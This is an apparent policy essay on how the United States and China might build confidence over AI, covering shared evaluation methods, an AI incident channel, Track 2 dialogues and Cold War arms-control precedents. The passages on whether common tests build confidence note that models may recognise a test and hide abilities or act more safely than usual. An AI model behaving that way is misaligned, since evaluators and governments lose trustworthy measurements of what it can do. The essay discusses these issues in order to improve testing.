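In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain took over as coordinator. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, which do not include China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

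The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises evaluators to define what they are measuring, check that a test measures it, record every change to their method and compare automatic grades with human ones. China can read and use this document without joining the network.

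The guidance recommends that evaluators always grade answers the same way when they compare models, but lets them vary the prompts to see each model at its best. This seems especially useful for rivals, because the United States and China could agree on common grading rules and keep their best elicitation techniques secret. However, neither side could tell whether a low score came from a weak model or from a laboratory that had not tried very hard.

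The guidance leaves out tests of safeguards, most of the special problems of testing agents, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. These would be among the most relevant tests for a government worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks. It makes sense for the members to begin with easier subjects, but the document shows only that ten friendly governments can agree on the basics. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, an account of the network's 2025 meeting in San Diego, describes what information evaluators should share as a question that was still open.

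China takes part in other channels. The British government led work on the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published in May 2024, with contributions from 30 countries, including China and the United States. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of Track 2 meetings, bring Chinese and Western scientists together. A meeting in Venice identified methods for checking claims about AI systems as a possible area of cooperation. In April 2025, Singapore hosted a conference where researchers from several countries, including China and the United States, drew up the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety that includes measuring risk.

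None of these channels amounts to joint testing by the American and Chinese governments, but the two countries' scientists have plenty of contact. Bucknall and colleagues report that China has been American researchers' largest foreign partner on AI safety papers since 2017. Singapore would be a natural host for a first joint test because it helped lead all three of the network's exercises and already brings scientists from both countries together.

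### Which areas of research are safest for rivals?

Bucknall and colleagues examined four areas of technical work on AI safety: shared protocols, shared infrastructure, evaluations and ways to verify claims about AI systems. For each, they considered whether cooperation could advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information or give someone a chance to do harm. They judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations.

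Protocols are relatively safe to share because they mostly record what both sides already know. The main danger is political, since countries and companies often use international standards to favour their own products. A definition of an "AI incident" or a standard for protecting model weights could be skewed in this way, but neither requires anyone to reveal a model.

Verification means checking a claim that someone has already made, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model, so the checker does not need to discover anything new about the model. However, inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security systems, and a country that helped design a checking tool could hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

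Sharing infrastructure can mean sharing testing software, which carries little risk, or computing clusters, which a partner could use to build something harmful. Among evaluations, tests for biased or false statements reveal little, but tests for hacking skill may expose elicitation techniques and sensitive knowledge. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure progress.

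This ranking is a reasoned judgement, not an experimental result, and the paper aims to compare risks rather than benefits, so it is a limited guide to priorities. A common glossary is safer than a joint hacking test, but a worried government would learn much less from it. There is also a precedent for sharing something more valuable. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and the United States benefited if Soviet weapons were harder to set off without permission. A technique for keeping an AI agent inside a test environment might meet the same two conditions.

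### What Washington and Beijing might exchange

Bessent spoke of exchanging best practices, which suggests sharing testing protocols rather than test items or models. Beijing may want to share less, since its public account left out testing. At a minimum, officials could exchange only documents that are already public.

In a discussion covered by China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, proposed that experts compare their testing methods. They could discuss how they evaluate loss-of-control risks, how they test systems that may act differently once they recognise a test, and how they build environments that actually contain a model. Neither government would have to restrain its own developers. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought standards and guidelines were more realistic than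 arms control, partly because the two sides lack the data that arms control would need.

In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) goes further, proposing that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That discussion would be technical exchange if the countries only compared their answers, and governance if they agreed on one and required companies to follow it.

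Beijing may be wary of sharing much, partly because former American officials value the talks as a source of insight into Chinese AI. It also worries about technology spreading abroad, and in October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), the responsible ministries said the controls would still allow normal international exchanges. Chinese experts may want a clear statement that discussing testing methods counts as a normal exchange before they go into detail.

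### Would common tests actually build confidence?

There are at least three reasons to doubt it. The most basic is that a model may behave differently in a test than in use. If it recognises the test, it may act more safely than usual or hide an ability. Two governments using the same flawed test would then make the same mistake, and their agreement could make both too confident.

Better tests can reduce this problem. The third joint exercise recommended realistic tasks and tools, partly so that models would be less likely to notice a simulation. It also recommended close attention to an agent's reasoning as well as its final action. Neither guarantees an honest result, but the subject is a promising one for rivals to discuss because both want to know when their own models are misleading them. A developer that knew a test's tasks in advance could also deliberately train a model to fail them,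 so each side has good reason to keep some tasks private.

Governments can also mislead by publishing accurate results selectively. A model that succeeds in one hacking attempt out of five will fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time. A government that runs ten batches of ten attempts therefore has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one batch with no successes, and it could publish only that batch to make the model look less capable than it is.

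The usual remedy for selective reporting is preregistration, which means recording the test plan before anyone sees the results. The institutes discussed preregistration and rules for reporting negative results after their first exercise. Rivals could exchange sealed plans, run their tests and then report every planned run. This would make selective reporting harder, though a government could still run secret trials before registering its plan.

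Reporting uncertainty ranges with test scores would help prevent rivals from mistaking random variation for a sudden advance. If a model solves 20 out of 40 hacking tasks, its true success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%, so a rise in its score from 50% to 60% could be noise.

The hardest problem is that a shared method does not show which model was tested. A government could run the agreed test on a cautious version and deploy another with fewer safeguards or better tools. Even an honest result may be out of date after the next update, and it does not cover a secret military model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest research on verifiable audits, which would let outsiders confirm that reported results are accurate. If such audits worked for secret models, they would solve much of this problem, but a government would still have to show that the audited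 model was the one it was using.

For now, the most practical approach is to test the same open-weight models in parallel. An American and a Chinese laboratory could both download two models, one from each country, and check that their files were identical. They could register a protocol, run public tasks, and exchange code and logs if their scores differed. Neither would have to trust the other's description of the models, and because the models and tasks would already be public, the main risk would be revealing a clever prompt.

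Two teams that ran a test like this on a public model would learn how much their scores can differ when both report honestly, and which engineer to ask about a difference. A surprising score in a later report would then be less likely to look like deception. The test would not show what either country's closed models can do, and a laboratory that reported honestly on a public model might still lie about a secret one.

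## How much can a meeting settle before it becomes a negotiation?

Two laboratories could compare scores on a public model with little government involvement. An AI incident channel needs more of it, because somebody has to answer messages on behalf of a state. Experts can still do much of the work by writing the channel's vocabulary and forms and rehearsing its use, but only governments can staff it or accept a duty to use it.

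### The parts of an incident channel

An incident channel has seven main parts, and some ask far more of a government than others:

| Part | Can experts settle it? | Does it commit a government? | Could it favour one side? | Does it need verification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glossary | Yes, though officials may prefer other words | No | A little, if one country's terms become the standard | No |
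| Contact list | No, they can only suggest offices | Yes, to answering | Hardly | A test message is enough |
| Message template | Yes | Only once a government adopts it | A little, depending on what it asks for | No |
| Exercise | Yes | No | A little, since players show how they think | No |
| Severity threshold | They can draft options | Yes, once a duty depends on it | Yes | Partly |
| Duty to notify | No | Yes | Yes, if one side knows more about its own companies | Yes, but silence is very hard to check |
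| Agreed response | No, but they can rehearse it | Yes, more than any other part | Yes | Yes, and only visible actions are easy to check |

A meeting becomes a negotiation when one side's answer on an item starts to depend on what the other side will accept. Discussion of a form rarely reaches that point, but discussion of a reporting threshold reaches it almost at once because each government wants the other to report more.

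The best-documented attempt at a glossary comes from the Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since October 2019. In February 2024 the two teams discussed their first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they compared definitions their governments had already published rather than trying to write shared ones. The glossary came out that August. Dong Ting of Tsinghua, who worked on it, valued it for showing why the two sides understand a term such as "meaningful human control" differently.

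A list of differences is useful, but a duty officer cannot use it to work out what "loss of control" means in an urgent message. Official glossaries can take much longer to produce. In Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a webinar with members of both teams, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua recalled that the five official nuclear powers needed ten years of difficult talks to agree on a glossary of nuclear terms.

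A **contact list** is probably the shortest document of all, but experts cannot write it. Before the Beijing summit in May 2026, Washington was waiting for Beijing to name a counterpart for AI talks, according to press reports cited in Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit*. A private organiser could collect the telephone number of every relevant engineer in both countries, but none of those engineers could say whether their government had ordered an intrusion.

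Xiao recommends that the two governments begin with designated emergency contacts and build from there. Karson and Koh suggest an "AI Risk Reduction Center" with a director from the State Department and a deputy from CAISI, the US government's model-testing centre. Their salaries would cost little, but deciding which agency should be in charge would be harder. Asia Society finds that no American institution is clearly responsible for either model evaluation or AI diplomacy with China, and that responsibility is just as scattered in Beijing.

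Experts could more or less finish the message template. Karson and Koh would start from existing work, such as the OECD's reporting framework and the AI Incident Database. But China does not belong to the OECD. In a survey of Chinese opinion, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes a warning from Cai Cuihong of Fudan University that China would not accept "being folded passively into" frameworks that the United States alone had defined. China is therefore more likely to accept a template that Chinese and American experts write together than one from Washington, even if nearly all the fields are the same.

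### Why a threshold is a political choice

Suppose that in one year AI agents from one country break into foreign networks 200 times. Twenty of these intrusions interrupt a service such as a hospital or power grid, and two kill someone. (The numbers are invented.) If the government had to send a notice for every intrusion, it would send about four a week. If it had to send notices only for interruptions, it would send fewer than two a month, and if only for deaths, it would send two a year.

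Experts can estimate these numbers and say which incidents a company would probably detect in time. But they cannot say how often a government should admit failures to its main rival, because that depends on how much embarrassment the government will tolerate and how much it fears that the rival will mistake an accident for an attack.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) identify seven choices in designing a reporting system and apply them to nine existing systems. The choices include the policy goal, who reports to whom, how far a risk must have developed before it counts, whether anyone enforces reporting, and what follows a report. The threshold for what counts depends mostly on the goal. A system that helps engineers learn should collect many near misses, while one that helps prevent a war needs a few urgent messages. A government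 has to choose between these goals, because measurement cannot determine which one it wants.

Definitions that look reasonable in a technical paper can also burden one country more than another. MacCarthy and Schonander note that China's models are almost all open source, so users can modify them without the developer's knowledge. A rule covering cases in which a developer loses control of a system it is running would probably weigh more on American companies, which keep their best models on servers they control and have the logs. A rule covering any serious misuse of a country's models would make Beijing responsible for users it cannot monitor.

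Secrecy limits the experts further. Under a US executive order of June 2026, a classified benchmark determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Asia Society attributes the secrecy to concern that published thresholds could reveal something about US cyber operations. An American professor at a private meeting would probably not know what the US threshold is, and an official who knew could not disclose it. But the professor could draft two or three possible thresholds and work through the same past incidents under each, so that officials could see what they would be agreeing to report.

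### Duties, responses and parallel promises

MacCarthy and Schonander insist that the official US-China dialogue should not be a negotiation, but suggest it might include a commitment to contact the other side between meetings if something urgent happens. That would be a vague duty to notify. They could reply that each government can make this promise whether or not the other does. In their view, the 2024 nuclear statement worked this way.

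Governments can make parallel promises instead of bargaining, at least where each gains from keeping its promise whatever its rival does. A government that wants to avoid blame for an accident usually gains by explaining it. It gains much less by reporting the theft of a frontier model, since the rival might go looking for the model too. So it seems likely that governments could make parallel promises to explain accidents, but would have to bargain over reporting thefts.

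The agreed response could range from a small courtesy to a serious restriction. If each side promised to acknowledge messages within an hour, it would need staff on duty overnight. Promising to wait a day before retaliating would limit each side's freedom in a crisis, and an attacker could exploit the delay. Experts can rehearse both, but the second promise is close to negotiated governance, and a government would be reckless to accept it without a good deal of bargaining and some way to verify the other side's account.

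### Did unofficial talks produce the 2024 nuclear statement?

The organisers of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue think they helped bring about Presidents Biden and Xi's endorsement of keeping humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, said in the webinar that participants had agreed on this principle and were proud when the presidents endorsed it. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* makes the stronger claim that five years of these discussions laid the groundwork for the presidents' decision.

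The timing fits, since Brookings reported in the spring of 2024, about seven months before the presidents met in Lima, that the two teams had reached a common understanding on the point. The idea also had an obvious route into government through Kahl, who had run policy at the Pentagon under Biden. American officials had few other ways to learn what Chinese specialists thought. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, another member of the American team, said in 2025 that the United States had published policies on military AI and that the team was still waiting for comparable Chinese ones.

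But a simpler explanation is that the White House already wanted the Lima statement and it was easy to accept, so the presidents might well have made it without any help. A year before Lima, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said that the White House was interested in engaging China on limiting AI's role in nuclear command, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). Experts told the magazine that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" on the subject, which made it an ideal one to start with.

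The timing does not settle this, because the dialogue began in 2019 and may have given the White House the idea. The people claiming credit also ran and hosted the talks. Testimony from an official who had used their work would be much stronger evidence, as would a sign that either government had resisted the principle and then changed its mind. Based on public information, the dialogue probably made the statement a little easier to agree on, perhaps by showing Washington that Beijing would not object to the topic, but the statement seems unlikely to have depended on it.

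The rest of the dialogue's record is thinner. By January 2025 the teams had held eleven rounds and published their glossary. Members of both delegations also wrote together about military AI for Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Xiao said they had worked hard on confidence-building measures, but that declining trust and technological competition had made the prospects for such measures more uncertain. The talks also got harder whenever new sanctions appeared. The 2026 incident channel reached the presidents through official trade talks, and US officials announced plans for it before the two leaders met, according to Kelly and colleagues.

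At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), by contrast, participants mostly tell governments what to do and leave the drafting to others. The Safe AI Forum organises the meetings, and most participants are eminent scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. They first met near Oxford in 2023 and met again in Shanghai in July 2025, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes their 2024 meetings in Beijing and Venice. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, calls on states to support AI safety institutes, prepare for emergencies and fund research on verification.

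Some of this has since happened, but it is difficult to credit the scientists. Britain and the United States had announced their safety institutes in 2023, before the Venice meeting. China's 2025 emergency response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, which is close to what the scientists proposed in their statement, but Karson and Koh connect it with President Xi's repeated calls for such preparation. The clearest effect, a more modest one, is that when Ruhl argued for an AI hotline in 2024, he could quote a warning of catastrophic risk that Chinese and Western scientists had signed together in Beijing. That made it harder to dismiss the concern as one country's propaganda, though it has not required anyone to commit staff.

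### What the exercises have shown

Schneider designed many of the scenarios for the Brookings-Tsinghua talks. The first were simple written hypotheticals, meant to get people away from their prepared positions. One combined AI with nuclear use, and she had wondered whether the group was ready to discuss it, but it was. Later scenarios covered the accidental use of AI-enabled weapons and AI-generated disinformation. When the teams could meet in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side and tried to keep an AI-enabled mistake from escalating a conventional war. Schneider wrote the scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had made the mistake.

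Published results are sparse. Lu Chuanying, a cyber security specialist on the Chinese team, remembered that almost everyone kept insisting on human control. He also learned from the games that AI could quickly give commanders better information and still add uncertainty that leads to escalation. Schneider said that the games revealed where the two sides misperceived each other, and that each side's choice of scenarios showed what it feared most. Neither gave an example of a misperception, though examples would be most useful to someone designing a channel.

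Mixed teams are a good way to build trust among the players, but they are a poor test of an incident channel, because in a real incident the two governments act separately and suspect each other. A better test would put the Americans and the Chinese in separate rooms, tell only one team what caused the incident, and let them communicate only through the draft template. The organisers could time how long the other team took to decide whether to believe the notice. They could then run the game again with a deliberate attack that the informed team passes off as an accident.

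Before the May summit, Xiao suggested that the two countries hold joint or parallel scenario exercises. In a parallel exercise, each government could use the officials who would be on duty in a real incident and later share only what it chose to. It would learn less about how the other side reacts, but more about its own staff. A small game can show that a form has no space for "we do not know yet", or that a message waited six hours for a translator, but neither kind of exercise can predict what a president would do.

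### The case for practical items at expert meetings

R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, said in a July 2026 conversation published by Brookings that people in government cannot sit through 100-hour dialogues or write 50-page studies of every element. If experts have already drafted and tried out a template, an official can revise it in an afternoon rather than spend a year developing one.

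It also helps that the subject is narrow and doesn't limit anyone's capabilities. Karson and Koh call a voluntary channel one of the cheapest instruments either government has for managing AI risk. Godek and Elmgren find that past US-China dialogues lasted when meetings were regular, the scope stayed narrow and both sides got practical benefits.

Who attends also matters. Ryan Hass of Brookings called the mismatched official talks in Geneva in 2024 "shambolic". Experts who have met for years are less likely to arrive with different agendas. Chris Meserole, who helped start the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, credits its survival partly to the teams having dinner together and publishing nothing for the first few years.

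In the early rounds, participants also exchanged memos on how AI systems fail, which Meserole thinks were among the most valuable parts of the exchange. A government that believes its rival does not understand the dangers may cut corners on its own safeguards because it expects the rival to rush ahead. The memos made that belief harder to hold. Discussing failures in concrete terms seems to have this advantage without requiring either government to sign anything.

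### The case against

The biggest problem for this approach is that governments negotiated the precedents it relies on. The 1963 hotline, the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents and the 1972 naval agreement all came from official delegations with authority to commit their countries. The naval talks were short and professional, but the participants were officers under instructions. The talks are good evidence that a narrow negotiation between competent officials can work, but much weaker evidence that a conference of scientists can replace one.

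Outsiders have sometimes supplied the idea for a confidence-building measure, as private scholars and two senators who helped them did for the nuclear risk reduction centres. That history supports having experts draft measures, provided someone with power wants the draft.

A second worry is that a broader agenda may keep scientists away. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that they need to be able to talk without fearing for their future travel or their employers' reputations. A session on measuring model behaviour is fairly safe, but if the organisers add one on what to tell the other government after a cyber incident, a researcher at a Chinese company may need permission to attend or may decide to stay at home. Shoker and colleagues disclose that some participants chose to remain anonymous even at the 2023 workshop that OpenAI co-hosted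 in the United States. Cai also warns against using AI security as a reason to treat scientific exchange as a security matter.

This worry is plausible, but it rests more on how researchers might react than on any known case of researchers leaving a dialogue. Organisers can reduce the risk by separating the sessions. At the 2025 Athens Roundtable, The Future Society held plenary sessions on AI capabilities and policy in the morning and closed-door discussions of urgent priorities, including preparation for serious incidents, later in the day. A scientist could in principle attend only the morning sessions.

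The strongest objection to expert meetings is that officials may like them because nothing follows from them. Edelman sees deniability as a strength because governments can take up an idea or walk away from it. But a minister under pressure to act on AI can point for years to a busy programme of workshops while no office has the job of answering a message. MacCarthy and Schonander's advice that the parties should not even aim for shared norms would make this inaction easier to excuse.

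Unofficial talks continued for more than two years after Geneva while official talks lapsed, but they did not stop the two governments from resuming official talks when frontier models alarmed them. The unofficial talks may, however, have made the lapse in official ones look less serious than it was.

Organisers can guard against drift by ending each meeting with a short list of decisions that only governments can make, with a deadline for each. The first decision could be which office will receive messages. If neither government has named one within six months, another workshop on templates will probably not help, and the experts should say so publicly.

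### Which convenor can carry the work into practice?

A good draft also needs a host that can get it to the people who would use it. Four kinds of convenor already work in this area, and each can take a draft a different distance:

| Convenor | Example | What it can carry into practice | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral state | Singapore | A joint exercise, and a draft that its diplomats deliver to both capitals | Power over either rival |
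| UN body | The Global Dialogue of July 2026 | A common form or vocabulary for many countries | Speed, secrecy and often companies |
| Research institute | Brookings and Tsinghua | Ideas, drafts and long personal contacts | Authority of any kind |
| Company forum | Frontier Model Forum | Changes in how its members record and report incidents | Chinese members, and a mandate to speak for a state |

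Scientists on both sides trust Singapore, but so far it has used that trust for research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers methods for assessing loss-of-control risk and secure infrastructure for evaluations, both of which a channel would eventually need. It sets priorities for researchers and doesn't require governments to act. The AI Verify Foundation and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, ran a workshop in Singapore that came closer to operational questions. Its summary, *Concordia AI and AI Verify Foundation AI Safety and Risk Management Workshop*, warns that companies may hide incidents if governments punish them too harshly for reporting. A neutral host could probably go further and run the two-room exercise, since both sides could travel there without either appearing to visit the other.

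The UN has the widest reach but the least focus. Its Global Dialogue followed six months of consultations and more than 1,500 written submissions, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first; most others put safety first. The United States took part only at working level. A UN transcript records Costa Rica's sensible proposal that countries develop shared terms and compatible incident reports before the next dialogue in 2027. Such work could spread a template that the United States and China had already tried, but the UN is a poor place to invent one for them, partly because, as Edelman points out, "intergovernmental" in UN language generally means that companies are not invited.

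Companies have the incident data, so their absence matters. The Frontier Model Forum's members could add a common template to their own procedures without waiting for a treaty or a summit. The forum already passes safety methods between companies. According to Asia Society, it is sharing the method behind a filter for dangerous nuclear questions that Anthropic developed with the US nuclear security agency. But no Chinese company belongs to the forum, and closer contact would be politically difficult. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the Mythos model. Chinese developers would need their own forum, or a neutral host willing to invite both groups.

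Research institutes are best at keeping people talking when governments have stopped, and their alumni sometimes move into decision-making positions. Meserole, for example, was running the Frontier Model Forum by 2025. For a US-China incident channel, the most workable arrangement would probably be for institutes in both countries to write the template, for Singapore to host the exercise with company engineers present, and for serving officials to observe. Those officials would then have to persuade their superiors to pay for overnight staff.

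## Do confidence-building measures lead to stronger agreements or take their place?

Governments that can agree on an AI incident channel might later agree on inspections or limits, or they might stop at the channel and treat the problem as solved. The usual example of the hopeful outcome is Europe, where governments moved between 1975 and 1990 from voluntary notices of military exercises to a treaty that required both Cold War alliances to cut their weapons.

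### From Helsinki to Vienna

In the *Helsinki Final Act* (1975), the 35 states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), the forerunner of today's OSCE, agreed to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. The measure was voluntary, and for the Soviet Union it covered only exercises within 250 kilometres of its European borders. Darilek (1998) recounts in *East–West Confidence-Building* that neither superpower really welcomed these measures. Neutral states pushed for them because they had no seat at the force-reduction talks that the two alliances had begun in 1973.

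The signatories wrote in 1975 that experience with the measures "could lead to developing and enlarging" them. Compliance over the next decade ranged from "spotty to non-existent", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* (1986), but experience with the measures did lead the signatories to develop and enlarge them by 1992.

| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 1992 |
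|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises to announce | Over 25,000 troops | From 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | From 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Foreign observers | If the host wishes | Mandatory above 17,000 troops | Mandatory from 13,000 troops |
| Inspections | None | Up to three a year in each country | The same, plus visits to check reported data |
| Exercises over 40,000 troops | No special rule | Only with a year's notice | At most one every two years |
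| Status | Voluntary | Politically binding | Politically binding |

The biggest change was that states could demand inspections. Under the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986), a state that doubted another's compliance could request an inspection, and the host could not refuse, though it could keep inspectors out of sensitive sites. The host had to reply within 24 hours and let the inspectors into the country within 36. The rules applied as far east as the Ural Mountains. They left a large loophole, because a government had to announce an exercise only when it began if the troops taking part had no advance warning. Darilek points out that a government could still use such an exercise to intimidate a neighbour during a crisis.

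The first Vienna Document, adopted in November 1990, added a yearly exchange of detailed military information and a duty to consult about unusual military activities. Two days later, members of the two alliances signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). It limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks in the area and also capped each one's artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters.

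### Did the early measures cause the later ones?

Each set of confidence-building measures clearly grew out of the previous one. In a 1994 text reprinted in IFSH's *OSCE-Yearbook 1995/1996* (1997), the participating states described each of the first two Vienna Documents as having "built upon and added to" earlier measures. It is much less clear that the measures led to the limits in the CFE treaty.

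The timing suggests that Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, helped make the Stockholm agreement possible. The talks had opened in January 1984, and delegates spent the first eighteen months arguing over whether to adopt general declarations, as the Soviet side wanted, or concrete measures, as NATO wanted. According to the U.S. Department of State, a substantial result became possible only in late summer 1986, when Moscow indicated that it would accept on-site inspection. The Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, linked the inspection agreement to Gorbachev's promise of more openness.

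Darilek finds "no clear, direct connection" between the Helsinki and Stockholm agreements and the CFE treaty, and attributes the treaty's cuts far more to the political revolutions in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Yet Darilek also credits the two agreements with helping to pave the way for the cuts. These claims are consistent only if the help was modest. Fisher (1998), in *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building*, also concludes that nobody has clearly established a causal link between the measures and the end of the East-West conflict. Citing a sceptical 1990 paper by the Canadian scholar James Macintosh, Fisher sets out three possibilities: the measures changed how the two sides saw each other, they helped along a change already under way, or they hardly mattered.

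The confidence-building measures agreed in Stockholm probably helped along a change already under way. In Stockholm the Soviet Union accepted for the first time that foreigners could demand to inspect its conventional forces deep inside its territory. The CFE treaty also relied on inspectors, and by the time it was signed, Soviet officers had been subject to foreign inspection rights for nearly four years. Without Stockholm, Gorbachev's government would probably still have agreed to cuts, but negotiators would have had less experience to draw on. The talks also kept diplomats in contact. Fisher notes that after the nuclear missile talks collapsed in late 1983, Stockholm was the only East-West arms control forum still active.

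There is less evidence that the measures made the two sides trust each other. Johan Jørgen Holst, a Norwegian defence scholar who helped develop the theory, hoped that cooperation on minor military matters would project "a concept of common security", as Fisher recounts. But Hughes (2024), in *Is security still the chiefest enemy?*, finds little indication that participants came to believe in each other's benign intent. Governments bargained competitively over how much to reveal, so transparency was incomplete. In 1989, for example, there were complaints that Soviet units were exercising under special names, which made it harder to work out which troops were taking part. Observers also learned more about what a rival's army could do than about what its leaders wanted. Hughes also finds that the rules did not keep up with new military technology. This would be a much bigger problem for AI,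 where a testing norm can be out of date within months.

The European record also suggests that rules about conduct are not necessarily easier to agree on than limits on forces. NATO wanted the CFE treaty to restrict large exercises and the movement of equipment out of storage, but negotiators dropped these provisions because time was short and the Soviet threat was fading. Darilek concludes that officials preferred cutting their forces to accepting restrictions on how they could use them. If relations between rivals improve quickly, governments may be able to agree on limits without working through every intermediate step.

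### Rules that spread without leading to limits

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement probably made encounters between the American and Soviet navies safer, but no treaty limiting their surface fleets followed. Instead, in 1989, the two governments signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities. Kulesa, Frear and Raynova (2016), in *Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, explain that the heads of the two armed forces saw a need to cover activities that the naval agreement left out, especially near each other's territory.

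The 1989 agreement applies to all armed forces, on land and in territorial waters as well as on the high seas. It restricts the dangerous use of lasers and forbids interference with the other side's command networks. The two sides can designate "special caution areas", where their forces must stay in contact with each other. The agreement sets out procedures for talking to a unit that strays into the other country by mistake or in an emergency, helping it with repairs and letting it leave. It also assigns radio frequencies and matches visual signals with set phrases and replies.

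So the naval rules led only to more rules of conduct. Even that took 17 years and happened under Gorbachev, so better relations may again explain much of it. The rules also spread unevenly among America's allies. By 2016, twelve NATO members had an incidents at sea agreement with Russia, but only four had one on dangerous military activities.

The provision on command networks is the closest precedent for AI. If one side detects interference and reports it, the other has to follow a procedure for stopping it. The United States and China could adopt a similar rule for AI agents that disrupt military networks, without first agreeing on who built an agent or why it was there.

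Regions with deeper disputes have made less progress. Krepon (1998), in *Conflict Avoidance, Confidence-Building, and Peacemaking*, argues that avoiding an accidental war takes little political will, while going further requires leaders to take risks on the dispute itself. India and Pakistan set up hotlines and agreed to announce large exercises, but their quarrel over Kashmir blocked more ambitious steps. Pakistan postponed an agreed exchange of military bands because officials thought it would be politically damaging. North and South Korea negotiated an extremely ambitious package but carried it out poorly. The AI channel between Washington and Beijing looks like one of Krepon's early steps that take little political will, and it could easily go no further while the two countries are at odds over chips and Taiwan.

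### The European measures since 2022

Ukraine used a Vienna Document procedure to ask Russia to explain its military activities on Ukraine's border in 2021, and Russia replied that it was "not obliged" to, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023). In January 2022 Russia stopped accepting verification visits, citing the pandemic, and it invaded the following month.

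The exchange of information then broke down between the countries that most needed it. The Czech Republic suspended its obligations towards Russia in July 2022, and Ukraine announced in November that it would not hand over its yearly data. According to TASS, a Russian foreign ministry official cited these defaults in March 2023 as a reason for withholding Russia's own data, and added that Ukraine's military might use the information. Most other states kept exchanging data, and fifty had supplied theirs by February 2023.

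The Vienna Document formally still applies to all 57 OSCE states and is politically binding on them, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025). In *From crisis to strategy*, Graef (2025) describes a deep crisis but thinks the OSCE could still help monitor a ceasefire and revise the rules on announcing and observing military exercises. Russia seems unenthusiastic, since its envoy to the Vienna arms control talks questioned in December 2026 whether the OSCE should have any part in a future arms control mechanism, according to Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026).

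These measures could not stop a government that had decided to invade. Their designers hoped at least to make an attacker choose between following the rules, which would risk exposure, and breaking them, which would warn its victim. Russia broke them, and its refusals were a warning, although satellites had already shown the troops gathering. The CFE treaty was binding, but Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023. Neither the treaty nor the confidence-building measures restrained Russia, so the invasion is a poor argument for preferring treaties.

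### Do they take the place of limits?

Desjardins (1996), in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures*, argues that diplomats had oversold confidence-building measures. In her view, the measures take as much painstaking negotiation as other ways of managing security and can fail just as easily, but produce fewer results. According to Fisher, Desjardins was also concerned that regional security specialists were applying the label to more and more kinds of contact between states, which might lead states to develop the process at the expense of security.

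Many states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons worry that confidence-building measures could take its place. A government that opposes a treaty can point to a voluntary measure when asked what it is doing. In the UN talks, Pakistan argued that confidence-building measures make sense only alongside binding rules, as Puscas records.

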